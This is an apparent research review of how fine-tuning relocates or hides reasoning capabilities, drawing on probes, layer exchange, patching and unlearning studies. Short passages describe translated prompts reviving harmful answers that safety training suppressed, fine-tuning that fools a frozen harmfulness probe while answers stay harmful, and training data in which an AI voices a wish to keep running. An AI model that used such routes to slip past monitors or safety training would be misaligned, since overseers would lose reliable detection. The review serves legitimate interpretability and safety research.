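A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, so its score depends on how it reasons as well as on what it knows. If fine-tuning changes the model's reasoning style, it may fail problems that it could still solve in its old style. Fine-tuning has then relocated the capability, which now depends on the model reasoning in the old style. Much of the evidence comes from off-model fine-tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on another model's outputs.

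### Training on another model's words

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), de la Fuente and Conmy compared the same training material in different wordings. GPT-4.1 wrote responses that expressed either concern for animals or an AI's wish to keep running. Then either GPT-4.1 or the student (the model to be trained, Qwen3.5-4B) rewrote the responses to spell out the reasons. They trained copies of the student on each version and tested them on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions unrelated to either theme.

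The untrained student got 73 to 74% of the questions right. Copies trained on the student's own rewrites got 67% and 69% on the two themes, while copies trained on rewrites by GPT-4.1 got between 57% and 60%. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger teacher than GPT-4.1, lowered accuracy about as much as GPT-4.1's did. Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the student, lowered it no more than the student's own.

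In a second set of runs, de la Fuente and Conmy trained a larger student, Qwen3-32B, on 9,963 responses in which Claude Opus answered questions from the perspective of a philosophy of impermanence. In some of these runs, they added answers to 2,956 general requests unrelated to the philosophy.

| Training data | GPQA score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| Opus's responses | 48 |
| Qwen's own responses on the same theme | 61 |
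| Opus's responses mixed with Sonnet's answers to general requests | 39 |
| Opus's responses mixed with Qwen's answers to general requests | 69 |
| Opus's responses first, Qwen's answers to general requests afterwards | 71 |

These models were not all measured in one session, so differences of a few points mean little. The last row is a recovery test, in which the student trained on answers to everyday requests that it had written before the damage. Such answers can't teach graduate-level science, especially to the model that wrote them, so for its score to recover, the student must have kept nearly all of what the questions require. Sonnet's answers to the same requests did not restore the score, which suggests that the recovery depended on who wrote the answers, not on the extra training.

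These scores come from finished runs, so they don't show when the loss occurred. They also cover a narrow range of tests. On the smaller student, de la Fuente and Conmy found no clear difference between the two kinds of rewrite on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On mathematics problems, the scores of all the trained copies fell by about the same amount.

### Answers that never arrive

Part of the GPQA loss came from questions that the model never finished answering. After a training run that updated all the weights of Qwen3-32B, the model gave a final answer to about 71% of the questions, down from 98%. Its overall score fell from 70% to 50.5%. Dividing each score by the share of questions answered gives an accuracy of about 71% on answered questions, both before and after training.

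The trained model left some questions unfinished, and it also scored lower than the original model on the questions it did finish. The unfinished questions were mostly ones that the original also found hard. The remaining questions were therefore easier, which could make the trained model seem to reason as well as before whenever it finished. A longer response limit would not have helped much, because the trained models reached their correct answers early or not at all.

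### Style against its rivals

Earlier work on off-model fine-tuning attributes the damage to an unfamiliar reasoning style. In this explanation, the student learns to reason like the teacher but does it badly, because its own training never prepared it for that style. The results of de la Fuente and Conmy fit this explanation, and they rule out some alternatives better than others.

Imitation of a weak teacher's mistakes is the easiest explanation to reject as the main cause, because training on responses from Sonnet and Opus also lowered scores. The subject of the training data can't explain the difference between the two kinds of rewrite, because both started from the same responses. It may explain part of the total loss, though, since Qwen3-32B lost 9 points even when it wrote the philosophical responses itself, compared with 22 points when Opus wrote them.

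Another possibility is that any text to which the student assigns very low probability forces large changes to its weights. This comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of style, because the rewrites that did the most damage were also the least probable under the student. But a small amount of unrelated text was enough to restore performance, which shows that the knowledge survived the changes, however large they were.

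The teacher's style might also be a poor method for any model, rather than a good one that doesn't suit this student. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that students trained on long reasoning examples learn to branch too much, starting new approaches without following any of them far enough to reach the solution. Removing the examples with the most frequent branching improved the students' results. Under either explanation, training on the student's old style should restore performance, because it would displace the habit learned from the teacher.

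Other researchers have since modified off-model fine-tuning to limit the damage, for instance by adding some of the student's own outputs.

### Five updates to bring reasoning back

Experiments in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) show more clearly how little training is needed to undo such a loss. Sheikh started with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which already solved about 95% of a set of 221 competition mathematics problems. He trained one copy on 579 of the model's own correct solutions to other problems, about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions, once each. Both copies still solved about 95% of the test problems.

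Sheikh then gave both copies 20 updates on everyday instructions with human-written answers, at three times the earlier learning rate. The once-trained copy stayed at 94.7%, but the drilled copy fell to 59.3%. For these scores, Sheikh began each response with the marker that opens the model's reasoning, so neither copy could skip the reasoning. The drilled copy often stopped after a few lines or repeated itself. Adding the word "Wait" whenever it stopped too soon recovered only 41% of the extra loss.

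A single update on new mathematics solutions raised the drilled copy's score from 59.3% to 84.7%. Five updates, or 160 examples, closed 98% of the gap between it and the once-trained copy, which hardly changed under the same retraining. To check that this retraining wasn't simply teaching mathematics, Sheikh used the original model's answers to chat prompts instead. These contained almost no mathematics but followed the pattern of opening a block of reasoning, working through the request and closing the block. Twenty updates on these answers closed the gap equally well.

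Sheikh had planned to count the loss as real incompetence if at least half of it remained under the "Wait" prompts. At least half did remain, but the retraining results contradicted that interpretation. A prompt that fails to bring out a capability is therefore weaker evidence of removal than retraining that fails to restore it.

These results have two limits. Sheikh trained with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so the training could not have erased anything in those weights. The results also concern a skill that the model had before this training. When Sheikh instead taught the model an efficient way to multiply in base 7, the same harsh round of instructions wiped out its accuracy, whether the model had seen each solution once or many times.

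### Which task does the prompt call for?

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2023) proposed an older hypothesis for why changing the prompt can matter so much. Under this hypothesis, a language model implicitly infers the task from the prompt, and fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. The old skill would remain intact, but the model would apply it to fewer prompts.

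They first tested the idea on small transformers that solved regression problems from examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on one family of problems made the models worse at another. They recovered some of the lost performance by rescaling the numbers so that a problem looked less like the fine-tuning data. For language models, whose fine-tuning data is mostly in English, they translated the prompts into other languages. This partly restored the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, which instruction tuning had weakened. It also brought back some of the harmful answers that safety training had suppressed.

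Bayes' rule shows how this could work:

odds of the old task = prior odds × evidence from the prompt.

Suppose a model's skill at an old task stays the same throughout fine-tuning. An English prompt fits the old and new tasks equally well, so the prompt doesn't change the odds between them. If the prior odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the old task, the model performs the old task 90% of the time. Fine-tuning then changes the prior odds to 1 to 9, and the rate drops to 10%. If a French version of the prompt is 81 times as likely under the old task as under the new one, the odds return to 9 to 1 and the rate returns to 90%.

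Success with a new prompt shows that the checkpoint already had the capability, because prompting, unlike retraining, doesn't change the weights. A failure in French is only weak evidence that the capability was lost, since the model may never have had the skill in that language.

### Learning rate, duration and reinforcement learning

The size of the loss also depends on the learning rate. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller rate greatly reduced the damage from fine-tuning on a specialist subject, with similar gains in that subject. None of the methods they tried, including this one, always prevented the damage. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports the same pattern for Llama-3.1-8B, where higher rates sometimes improved the new skill but caused large drops in old ones.

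In Qwen2.5 models, the drops in different old capabilities were also highly correlated across training settings. Either a change in how the model answers or general damage to the weights would produce this correlation, because both affect many tests at once.

We can use the drilled model to compare the effects of learning rate and duration. The table shows how many more points it lost than the once-trained model when both were trained on the same instructions.

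| Learning rate | After 20 updates | After 60 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 36.2 | 55.2 |

Sixty updates at the lower rate and 20 at the higher one have the same summed learning rate, yet the losses are 13.1 and 36.2 points. The sum of squared learning rates, the natural axis for the slow decay that Luo and colleagues measured, doesn't match the losses either. It triples between 20 and 60 updates at the lower rate, but nearly all of the loss has already occurred by update 20.

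Longer training can reverse a loss. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that when models learned from long worked solutions, their performance in other fields first fell, then recovered and kept improving. Someone who tested only an early checkpoint would have concluded that the training harmed performance in those fields.

The training method matters as well. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so it mostly practises its own style. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning preserved old capabilities significantly better than supervised fine-tuning did at similar performance on the new task. They relate the amount of forgetting to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's outputs before and after training, measured on the new task. For two distributions *p* and *q* over possible outputs *y*,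 it is

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) log(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)),

which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as *q* gives less probability to outputs that are common under *p*.

The advantage of reinforcement learning may come less from rewards than from training on the model's own text. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone and found that reinforcement learning carried over well to other fields, while supervised fine-tuning often caused forgetting. A later version attributes the difference to training on the model's own current outputs, whether with rewards or supervised examples. This agrees with the GPQA results, in which supervised fine-tuning did less harm when the student had written the training text.

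However, the divergence can't show whether a capability was removed, because a new style and a loss of knowledge both change the outputs. A large divergence also doesn't always make a capability fragile. Sheikh moved one model three quarters as far from the original as the drilled one, without repeating any solutions, and the harsh training didn't harm it.

### What one fixed prompt records

A checkpoint curve usually comes from one prompt format, applied unchanged from the first checkpoint to the last. Let *s*(*t*) be the share of responses at step *t* in which the model reasons in its old way, *a*(*t*) its accuracy in those responses, and *b*(*t*) its accuracy in the rest. The score is then

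*P*(*t*) = *s*(*t*) × *a*(*t*) + (1 − *s*(*t*)) × *b*(*t*).

The curve can fall because *s* falls, even if the model solves problems as well as ever when it does reason.

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, measured these quantities every 100 steps while fine-tuning four reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers came with explanations but no separate block of reasoning. By the end, Qwen3-8B produced a complete block of reasoning on only 60% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It got 98% of those problems right and 80% of all the problems right, so it got about 53% right when the reasoning was missing or incomplete. If both accuracies stay fixed, every 10-point fall in *s* lowers overall accuracy by 4.5 points. But they may change, and, as in the GPQA results, the 98% could be inflated if the model kept reasoning mainly on easier problems.

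On the chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B's score continued to rise while the share of its responses with valid reasoning fell to zero. The layout of the training data also affected whether a model still reasoned. Llama-R1-8B reasoned on all the GSM8K problems if each training answer followed an empty reasoning block, but on only 58% if the block was left out.

Sheikh tested the original model before and after the 20 updates on everyday instructions. Before them, it solved 74.7% of the problems when it could respond freely and 94.7% when Sheikh opened its reasoning block. Afterwards, it solved about a third at most when responding freely, because it no longer opened the block, but 95.6% when Sheikh opened it. A curve of the free-response scores would drop by at least 40 points, while a curve of the scores with the block opened would stay nearly flat, even though both come from the same weights.

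The difference between the drilled and once-trained copies also looked smaller under the free prompt. They ended 9.7 points apart with that prompt and 35.4 points apart with the reasoning block opened.

A fixed prompt can also give the wrong date for the loss of a capability. On an arithmetic search task, models that had not been drilled began to skip the search in half of their responses within about five updates of training on bare answers. After 20 updates, they still solved 73 to 76% of the problems when Sheikh forced them to reason, compared with about 78% at the start. A curve from free responses would show the change in habit within the first few updates, but the ability to search had barely declined after 20.

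## How can one tell whether a capability has moved inside the network?

Retraining and new prompts can show that a capability survived fine-tuning, but not which parts of the network it now depends on. Probes are the easiest way to look for those parts, but they only show what information the internal states hold. Researchers can come closer to showing what the model uses by intervening, which means altering states or weights and recording the effect on the answer. To show that a capability has moved, they need to intervene on both the old checkpoint and the new one.

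### Frozen and refitted probes

Suppose a probe can read people's birth months from layer 12 of the original model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) distinguishes two ways to use such a probe on later checkpoints. A frozen probe, which is fitted once and applied unchanged, tests whether the information is still there in its old form. A refitted probe, which is trained again at each checkpoint, tests whether the information is there in any form that a simple classifier can learn.

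| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The information is still at this site in much the same form |
| Fails | Works | The information is still at this site in a different form |
| Fails | Fails | A simple classifier can no longer read the information at this site |

A uniform shift in the activations alone can make a frozen probe fail. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and, in this example, classifies a statement as true if the sum is above zero. Suppose true statements score +1 and false ones −1, and fine-tuning adds 3 to every score. The scores become +4 and +2, so the frozen probe classifies every statement as true. The two groups are still as far apart as before, so a refitted probe can separate them perfectly by moving the threshold.

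*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a shift of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned models to lower the score that a frozen probe gave to harmful answers. The activations soon crossed the probe's decision boundary, but the answers stayed harmful, and a newly trained probe could still separate harmful answers from harmless ones. This is an extreme case because the training directly targeted the probe's score.

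Frozen probes can also lose accuracy when training doesn't target them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports nine such cases during continued training. In all nine, an affine map, which can rotate, stretch and shift the new states to match the old ones, restored the probe's performance. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance. The map is fitted using only both checkpoints' states for the same inputs, without labels, so it can't learn the property from labels as a refitted probe could.

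Many frozen probes still work, however. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two fine-tuned versions of each, the developer's chat model and a model trained on reasoning text written by DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning had rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°. Yet the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set.

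Geometry explains part of this. After a rotation by θ, the old direction retains a fraction cos θ of the separation between the classes, or 82% at 35°. The models trained on DeepSeek-R1's text kept 88 to 98%. But AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the prompts, so it can't detect a uniform shift in the scores. A monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed score could stop working while its AUC stays the same.

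If the refitted probe also fails, the information may be gone, or it may be at another layer or token position, or in a form that a linear classifier can't read. It therefore makes sense to fit probes at every layer and at several positions. But a change in the best layer for reading birth months from 12 to 20 doesn't establish relocation, because the information is often readable at many layers at once and the model may use it at only one of them.

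### Readable but unused

Ravulapalli and Chadha gave models a list that assigned a task to each of several names, then asked for one person's task. When a model answered wrongly, a probe could often still read the right task from its internal state. They give a counterexample to the inference that the information was lost between that state and the output.

Let the correct answer *Z* be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of *Z* − 2, then picks the answer with the higher score. The scores are (0, −2) when *Z* is 0 and (0, −1) when *Z* is 1, so the model always answers 0. A probe that reads *Z* from the internal state is right every time the model is wrong. But *Z* can also be read from the output scores, because the second score differs between the two cases. The error therefore comes from how the model chooses between the scores, not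 from a loss of information.

One test used Pythia-1.4B at the end of pretraining and 193 questions that the model had answered wrongly. A decoder trained on the final internal state had no detectable advantage over one trained on the output scores. Both decoders answered few questions correctly (14% and 18%), so the test could have missed a real difference.

A probe may also respond to surface cues instead of the property it is meant to detect. On a second test set, Tsatsos found that the probes outperformed classifiers that saw only the words of the prompt by as little as 0.03 in AUC. The probes also flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. If a probe responds mainly to alarming words, its success after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the model can still judge harm.

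In Luo and colleagues' artificial grammar, the model's internal states for deleted and permitted expansions of the same meaning began to diverge at about the same time as its predictions after deleted expansions began to get worse. This suggests that the similarity of the states reflected information the model relied on.

### The layers that change most

Another approach is to look for the layers that fine-tuning changed most. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared Mistral-7B and OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion weights before and after supervised fine-tuning. The middle layers were fairly stable, while the last layers changed most in weights and internal states. In the largest model, a similarity score with a maximum of 1 stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94. Zhao and colleagues conclude that catastrophic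 forgetting happens mainly in the top layers.

The size of a change is weak evidence for that conclusion, because later layers may amplify a small change in the internal states or be little affected by a large one. The result also depends on the measure. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At layer 22, the activations before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. Chopra then translated both sets of activations into features, using a fixed dictionary that others had learned from the original model, and the similarity fell to 0.56. So a high cosine similarity doesn't show that fine-tuning left a capability unchanged. The low feature similarity doesn't show damage either, since a fixed dictionary can be inaccurate for a changed model,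 just as a frozen probe can.

### What each intervention can establish

Layer exchange, activation patching and ablation all test whether part of a network causes a behavior. Ablation means switching off a component, for example by replacing its output with zero or with its average over many inputs.

| Method | What a clear effect establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Layer exchange | Changes to these layers' weights are enough to produce or undo the effect in the hybrid | Where the model computes the effect, and whether the two parts merely fail to fit together |
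| Activation patching | The states at this layer and position can carry the difference into the other model | Which earlier computation created the difference |
| Ablation | The intact model depends on this component for the task | Whether the component does the work itself or supports another that does |

Layer exchange is the least precise of the three methods because each test replaces everything below or above a chosen depth. A hybrid may also fail only because its two parts no longer work together, which is one possible explanation for the layer profiles of the speech models. Laubrock notes that exchanging all the layers below a given depth has the same effect as patching the states at every position there. Agreement between the two methods is therefore not independent confirmation.

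Patching states between checkpoints is more informative when done in both directions. If states from the old checkpoint restore an answer in the new one, the layers above the patch can still use them. If states from the new checkpoint spoil the answer in the old one, the problem is already present in those states. Unequal results in the two directions often mean that several sites contribute.

Ablation, or switching off a component, is the most direct test of what a model needs, but a negative result is hard to interpret because another component may take over. Replacing a component's output with its average is usually safer than replacing it with zero, which later layers may never encounter in normal use. A component can also matter because it interferes with a skill. When Jain and colleagues deleted a few neurons, the old counting skill returned, so those neurons had been hiding the skill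 and were not necessarily the ones that performed it.

### Models that misread their own information

Laubrock combined probes, layer exchange and patching in *Represented but misread*. He studied six base models of 4 to 12 billion weights (two sizes of Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5) and their post-trained versions. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, usually through supervised fine-tuning followed by training on preferences or rewards. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 German chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

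He scored each judgement by its sensitivity,

*d*′ = √2 × *z*(AUC),

where AUC is the chance that the model leans more towards "AI" for a random AI text than for a random human one, and *z* converts this probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a *d*′ of 0, an AUC of 83% gives 1.35, and a negative value means that the model tends to rank the texts the wrong way round. A general habit of answering "human" affects all texts alike and so doesn't change *d*′.

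Probes at the last position of the prompt separated the texts well, with median sensitivities of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. The sensitivity of the models' answers, however, was often near zero or negative. After post-training, Qwen3 scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments, ranking only about 24% of pairs correctly. Classifiers based on word counts did about as well as the probes, so the probes relied on fairly ordinary clues.

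Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and text type, but it fell with all three prompt wordings in only 8. The average drop was only 0.10 for OLMo 2 and 0.06 for OLMo 3. The general decline is therefore better established than the decline in any one model.

Three of the base models have public checkpoints from each stage of post-training. In most cases, the change came during supervised fine-tuning. On the textbook summaries, Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at that stage and stayed near zero through the next three stages. OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50 and then barely changed. In one version of OLMo 3, however, sensitivity on the chats declined only during preference training.

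### Early weights, later positions

Swapping layers between the base and fine-tuned models suggested that changes in the early layers caused the drop in sensitivity on the textbook summaries. When Laubrock combined the first 8 layers of the fine-tuned Apertus model with the last 24 of the base model, sensitivity fell from 0.43 to −0.50. With the first 8 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, it was 0.59. In OLMo 2, the first 6 fine-tuned layers were enough to produce the whole drop. Zhao and colleagues found that the last layers change most in OLMo 2 models, so the layers that changed most were not the ones that mattered most for this judgement.

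The hybrids also had effects of their own. The Apertus hybrid that scored −0.50 did much worse than the fine-tuned model, which scored −0.04. On the chats, early layers from the base models removed all or most of the effect of fine-tuning, but early layers from the fine-tuned models did not reproduce it. These results are good evidence that early weights contribute to the effect, but they don't show that early weights account for all of it.

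Laubrock then patched states at 12 depths in the same two models. From layer 14 onward, the positions after the text carried the change in both models. Patching the text states had no effect at any depth in OLMo 2. In Apertus, however, inserting the fine-tuned model's text states into the base model at layers up to 12 transferred 22 to 46% of the change.

Changing the weights in an early layer can have an effect at later token positions, because every layer processes every position. For example, the change can alter how the states at the question take up information from the text. The result still does not show that the capability moved to another position, because the base model's answer also had to pass through the positions after the text.

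### Where the probes got worse

The title *Represented but misread* suggests that fine-tuning leaves the information alone and changes only how the model reads it. Laubrock's probe results at the text positions are consistent with this. Probes trained on one checkpoint and tested on the other lost at most 0.15 in average sensitivity at any depth. But the probes for the two longer kinds of text mostly scored the maximum, so only the chats provided a real test.

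At the last position, where the answer forms, the same transfer lowered average sensitivity by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Refitted probes could still read the information there, but less well than before in both Gemma 3 models, OLMo 3 and Qwen3. In Gemma 3 4B, their sensitivity on the textbook summaries fell by 0.90. Results were mixed for Apertus, and OLMo 2 showed no decline. So in four of the six models, post-training made the information itself harder to read at this position, rather than only changing how the model read intact information.

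In a separate experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 news articles correctly labeled as written by a human or an AI. Sensitivity on the newspaper segments reached 2.18, compared with −0.06 when the labels were random, but on the chats it was −0.58. A probe for AI-written news in the base model also ranked the chats in the wrong order, and the fine-tuned model's answers on the chats followed that probe fairly closely (rank correlation 0.68). The training seems to have connected the answer to a signal the base model already had, even where that signal was misleading.

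### Negated statements

Post-training can also correct a model's judgements. Laubrock asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. In every base model, a probe could perfectly separate the true statements from the false, but the sensitivity of the model's answers was only 0.80 in OLMo 2 and −0.88 in Apertus. Supervised fine-tuning raised sensitivity to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and to 4.54, the highest possible value, in Apertus. The Gemma 3 models also improved. Qwen3 and OLMo 3 started with perfect scores, and OLMo 3 then got slightly worse.

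The training data may explain why the two judgements changed in opposite directions. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and a sample of Apertus's. He found many requests to judge whether a statement was true (thousands for OLMo 2 and an estimated 2,300 for Apertus), but none to judge who had written a text. This is a correlation in two datasets, and a search for set phrases can miss requests that are worded differently.

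In OLMo 2, fine-tuning changed the representation of the statement itself. When Laubrock inserted the fine-tuned model's states at the statement into the base model, they transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12, 33% at layer 16 and none from layer 20 onward. The states after the statement transferred 37% at layer 12 and 97% at layer 16. The base model's upper layers could therefore already use the improved representation. In Apertus, the states at the statement never transferred more than 23% of the improvement, and those after it transferred most of it.

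The figures for OLMo 2 show the effect passing from one position to another within a single run, as later positions use information from the statement and carry the result forward. This is the ordinary flow of information, not relocation by fine-tuning. To detect relocation, researchers have to map which parts of the network the capability depends on at two checkpoints and compare the maps.

### The same answers from a different division of work

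A stable score doesn't guarantee a stable map. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested whether a change in a model's late layers works by itself or needs matching changes earlier. He built all four combinations of early and late layers from a base model and its fine-tuned descendant. Let *Y*(early, late) be how strongly a combination prefers the descendant's next token over the base model's. The effect of replacing the late layers is

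Δ(base) = *Y*(base, tuned) − *Y*(base, base)

when the early layers come from the base model, and

Δ(tuned) = *Y*(tuned, tuned) − *Y*(tuned, base)

when they come from the descendant. The difference, *C* = Δ(tuned) − Δ(base), is near zero if the late change works equally well on either model's early states. It is positive if the late change works better with the descendant's own early layers.

The late layers of OpenMath2, a mathematics model descended from Llama-3.1-8B, depend little on the changes to its early layers. On mathematics prompts, the late layers increased the preference for OpenMath2's tokens by 3.43 when they followed the base model's early layers and by 3.28 when they followed OpenMath2's own. On a broader set of prompts, *C* ranged from −0.54 for OpenMath2 to 2.20 for an instruction-following model with the same ancestor. A large change in the late layers can therefore either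 work on its own or depend on changes in earlier layers.

These models had learned from different data, so Zhou also trained pairs of models to give identical answers. One model in each pair received ordinary instructions to answer in a format such as JSON, and the other received made-up codes for the same formats. Both followed the requested format at least 99.8% of the time. But *C* was higher with the codes, by 5.56 in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the difference was positive in all six pairs. Testing only the answers would not have revealed this difference in how computation was distributed across the layers.

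The experiment changed the inputs, though, and a model has to interpret an unfamiliar code somewhere before it can act on it. Zhou also compared separately trained models rather than tracking one model over time. The result shows that different arrangements can produce the same answers, but not that fine-tuning moved an existing capability from one arrangement to another.

### A test for relocation

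To establish that a capability has moved, one must show that it persists, that it no longer depends on the old components, and that it now depends on new ones. In the birth-date example, researchers could ablate a component M in the middle layers and a component N in the later layers, before and after fine-tuning. The table gives invented accuracies for three possible outcomes.

| Checkpoint | Intact (%) | M off (%) | N off (%) | Both off (%) |
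|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 98 | 6 | 97 | 5 |
| After, if the lookup moved from M to N | 96 | 95 | 7 | 5 |
| After, if the lookup stayed in M | 96 | 6 | 95 | 5 |
| After, if M and N can replace each other | 96 | 94 | 95 | 5 |

Without the column for both components switched off, the last case would look as if neither component was involved. The capability may also move only partly, and then switching off either component would lower accuracy somewhat.

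Switching off component N could also lower the birth-date score because N had become necessary for writing any answer at all, even if M still looked up every date. A control task, such as completing ordinary sentences, would reveal this. Researchers can then use patching to check whether N carries the date. If it does, taking N's output from a question about one person and inserting it into a question about another should change the answer to the first person's date.

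These tests require that the model still show the capability. If the fine-tuned model no longer answers direct questions but still completes biographical sentences, researchers should use the sentences at both checkpoints. Retraining the model first would undermine the test, because the retraining itself could create the new site. If researchers found N by searching hundreds of components for the largest effect, they should confirm the result on new questions and preferably in a second training run.

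Testing the checkpoints in between would also show how the capability moved. If it moved gradually, the model's dependence on M would fall as its dependence on N rose. If the model instead lost the capability and later relearned it in N, at some checkpoints neither component would supply the dates, and a recovery test on those checkpoints would find little left.

### Concepts that return and heads that trade roles

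Earlier work gives some support to the idea that networks can rebuild a function elsewhere. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), Lo, Cohen and Barez pruned neurons associated with particular concepts and then retrained the models, whose performance recovered quickly. Advanced concepts reappeared in earlier layers, and pruned concepts moved to neurons that already responded to similar meanings.

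The old site clearly stopped mattering, because the researchers had deleted it. But the capability was interrupted, and the retraining could have taught part of it again. The experiment shows that a concept can move to a new place in a network after damage, but it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning moves concepts.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues tracked undamaged models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights through 300 billion tokens of pretraining and looked for the components behind several simple tasks. Over time, different attention heads took over the same roles, while the overall method for solving each task stayed the same. This is closer to relocation, since the ability persisted as its parts changed. But pretraining is much longer than most fine-tuning and uses more varied data, so we can't infer from this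 how often such changes happen in a few hundred steps on a narrow task.

In later work on fine-tuned models, Zhou found that fine-tuning can divide work between layers in different ways. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that when lower layers stayed fixed during fine-tuning, the loss of a model's refusals reappeared in higher layers.

Being able to reverse a loss at one layer therefore doesn't mean that the loss had to occur there. If inserting the original model's states at layer 15 brings back the birth dates, the layers above can still turn those states into the right answer. But protecting the first 15 layers during fine-tuning might not have kept the dates available, because training could have produced the same failure in the higher layers.

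A similar problem arises when editing facts. Hase and colleagues (2023, cited by Lee and colleagues) found that the layer where causal tracing, a form of activation patching, locates a fact is not the best layer for editing it. In the biography experiment of Zheng and colleagues, protecting the bottom layers by freezing them preserved less than half of the old accuracy.

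## When is a capability really gone?

Most of the lost capabilities described so far came back after a little retraining or a change of prompt. But ordinary fine-tuning isn't meant to destroy anything, so these cases are weak evidence about whether training can remove a capability. Unlearning, by contrast, is further training meant to delete chosen knowledge from a model, such as facts that would help someone build a weapon, while leaving the rest intact.

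### Retraining on some facts, testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if the final weights would look no different had the true answer been the other year. If *Y* is the answer, *θ* the weights before unlearning and *U*(*θ*) the weights afterwards, this means

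*I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a large language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a recovery test. They make the model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrain it on four fifths of them (628 questions) and score it on the remaining fifth (157 questions). All the questions are multiple choice with four options. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

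The experiments used mainly Llama 3 8B and tested three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the loss on the facts to be forgotten while lowering it on other text. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disturbs the model's internal states on prompts about the unwanted topic. The third method trains the model on wrong answers.

Three of the four datasets held facts from pretraining, such as the years of major 20th-century events. On these, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Even when RMU was strong enough to push accuracy on the other material down to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the event years.

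The fourth dataset contained birth years of invented people, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU again left a high recovery rate, but the other two methods brought it below 35%, about what guessing would give. A model that had never seen these birth years reached at best 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model scored 95%, that would be a recovery rate of 33%. The test therefore detected almost no remaining knowledge of the birth years after two of the three methods.

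Guessing also slightly inflates the 88% recovery rate. If the original model scored 80% and the unlearned model scored 70.4%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but correcting both scores for guessing would lower it to about 83%.

The birth-year result corrects an earlier one. In the first version of the dataset, some invented people shared a name but had different birth years, and retraining brought the facts back. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger fixed the data, and retraining no longer brought the facts back when the unlearning method was gradient difference or training on wrong answers. They now advise researchers to test unlearning on facts from pretraining, because a test on fine-tuned facts may make a method look better than it is.

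### Why did the birth years disappear?

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are therefore easy to reverse. This is plausible, because teaching a model 785 birth years moves its weights only a short way, and raising the loss on the same birth years may move them most of the way back. In pretraining, the model may have read about an event in many documents and many wordings, so there is no single small change to the weights to reverse.

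The invented facts are also random, unlike the others. A random birth year has no connection to anything else the model knows, so retraining on some people might do little to bring back the rest. A result from Zheng and colleagues counts against this as the main explanation. Their biographies were just as random, but their model had learned them in pretraining, and 96% of the answers came back. The comparison is imperfect because their model forgot the biographies as a side effect, not because anyone had tried to delete them.

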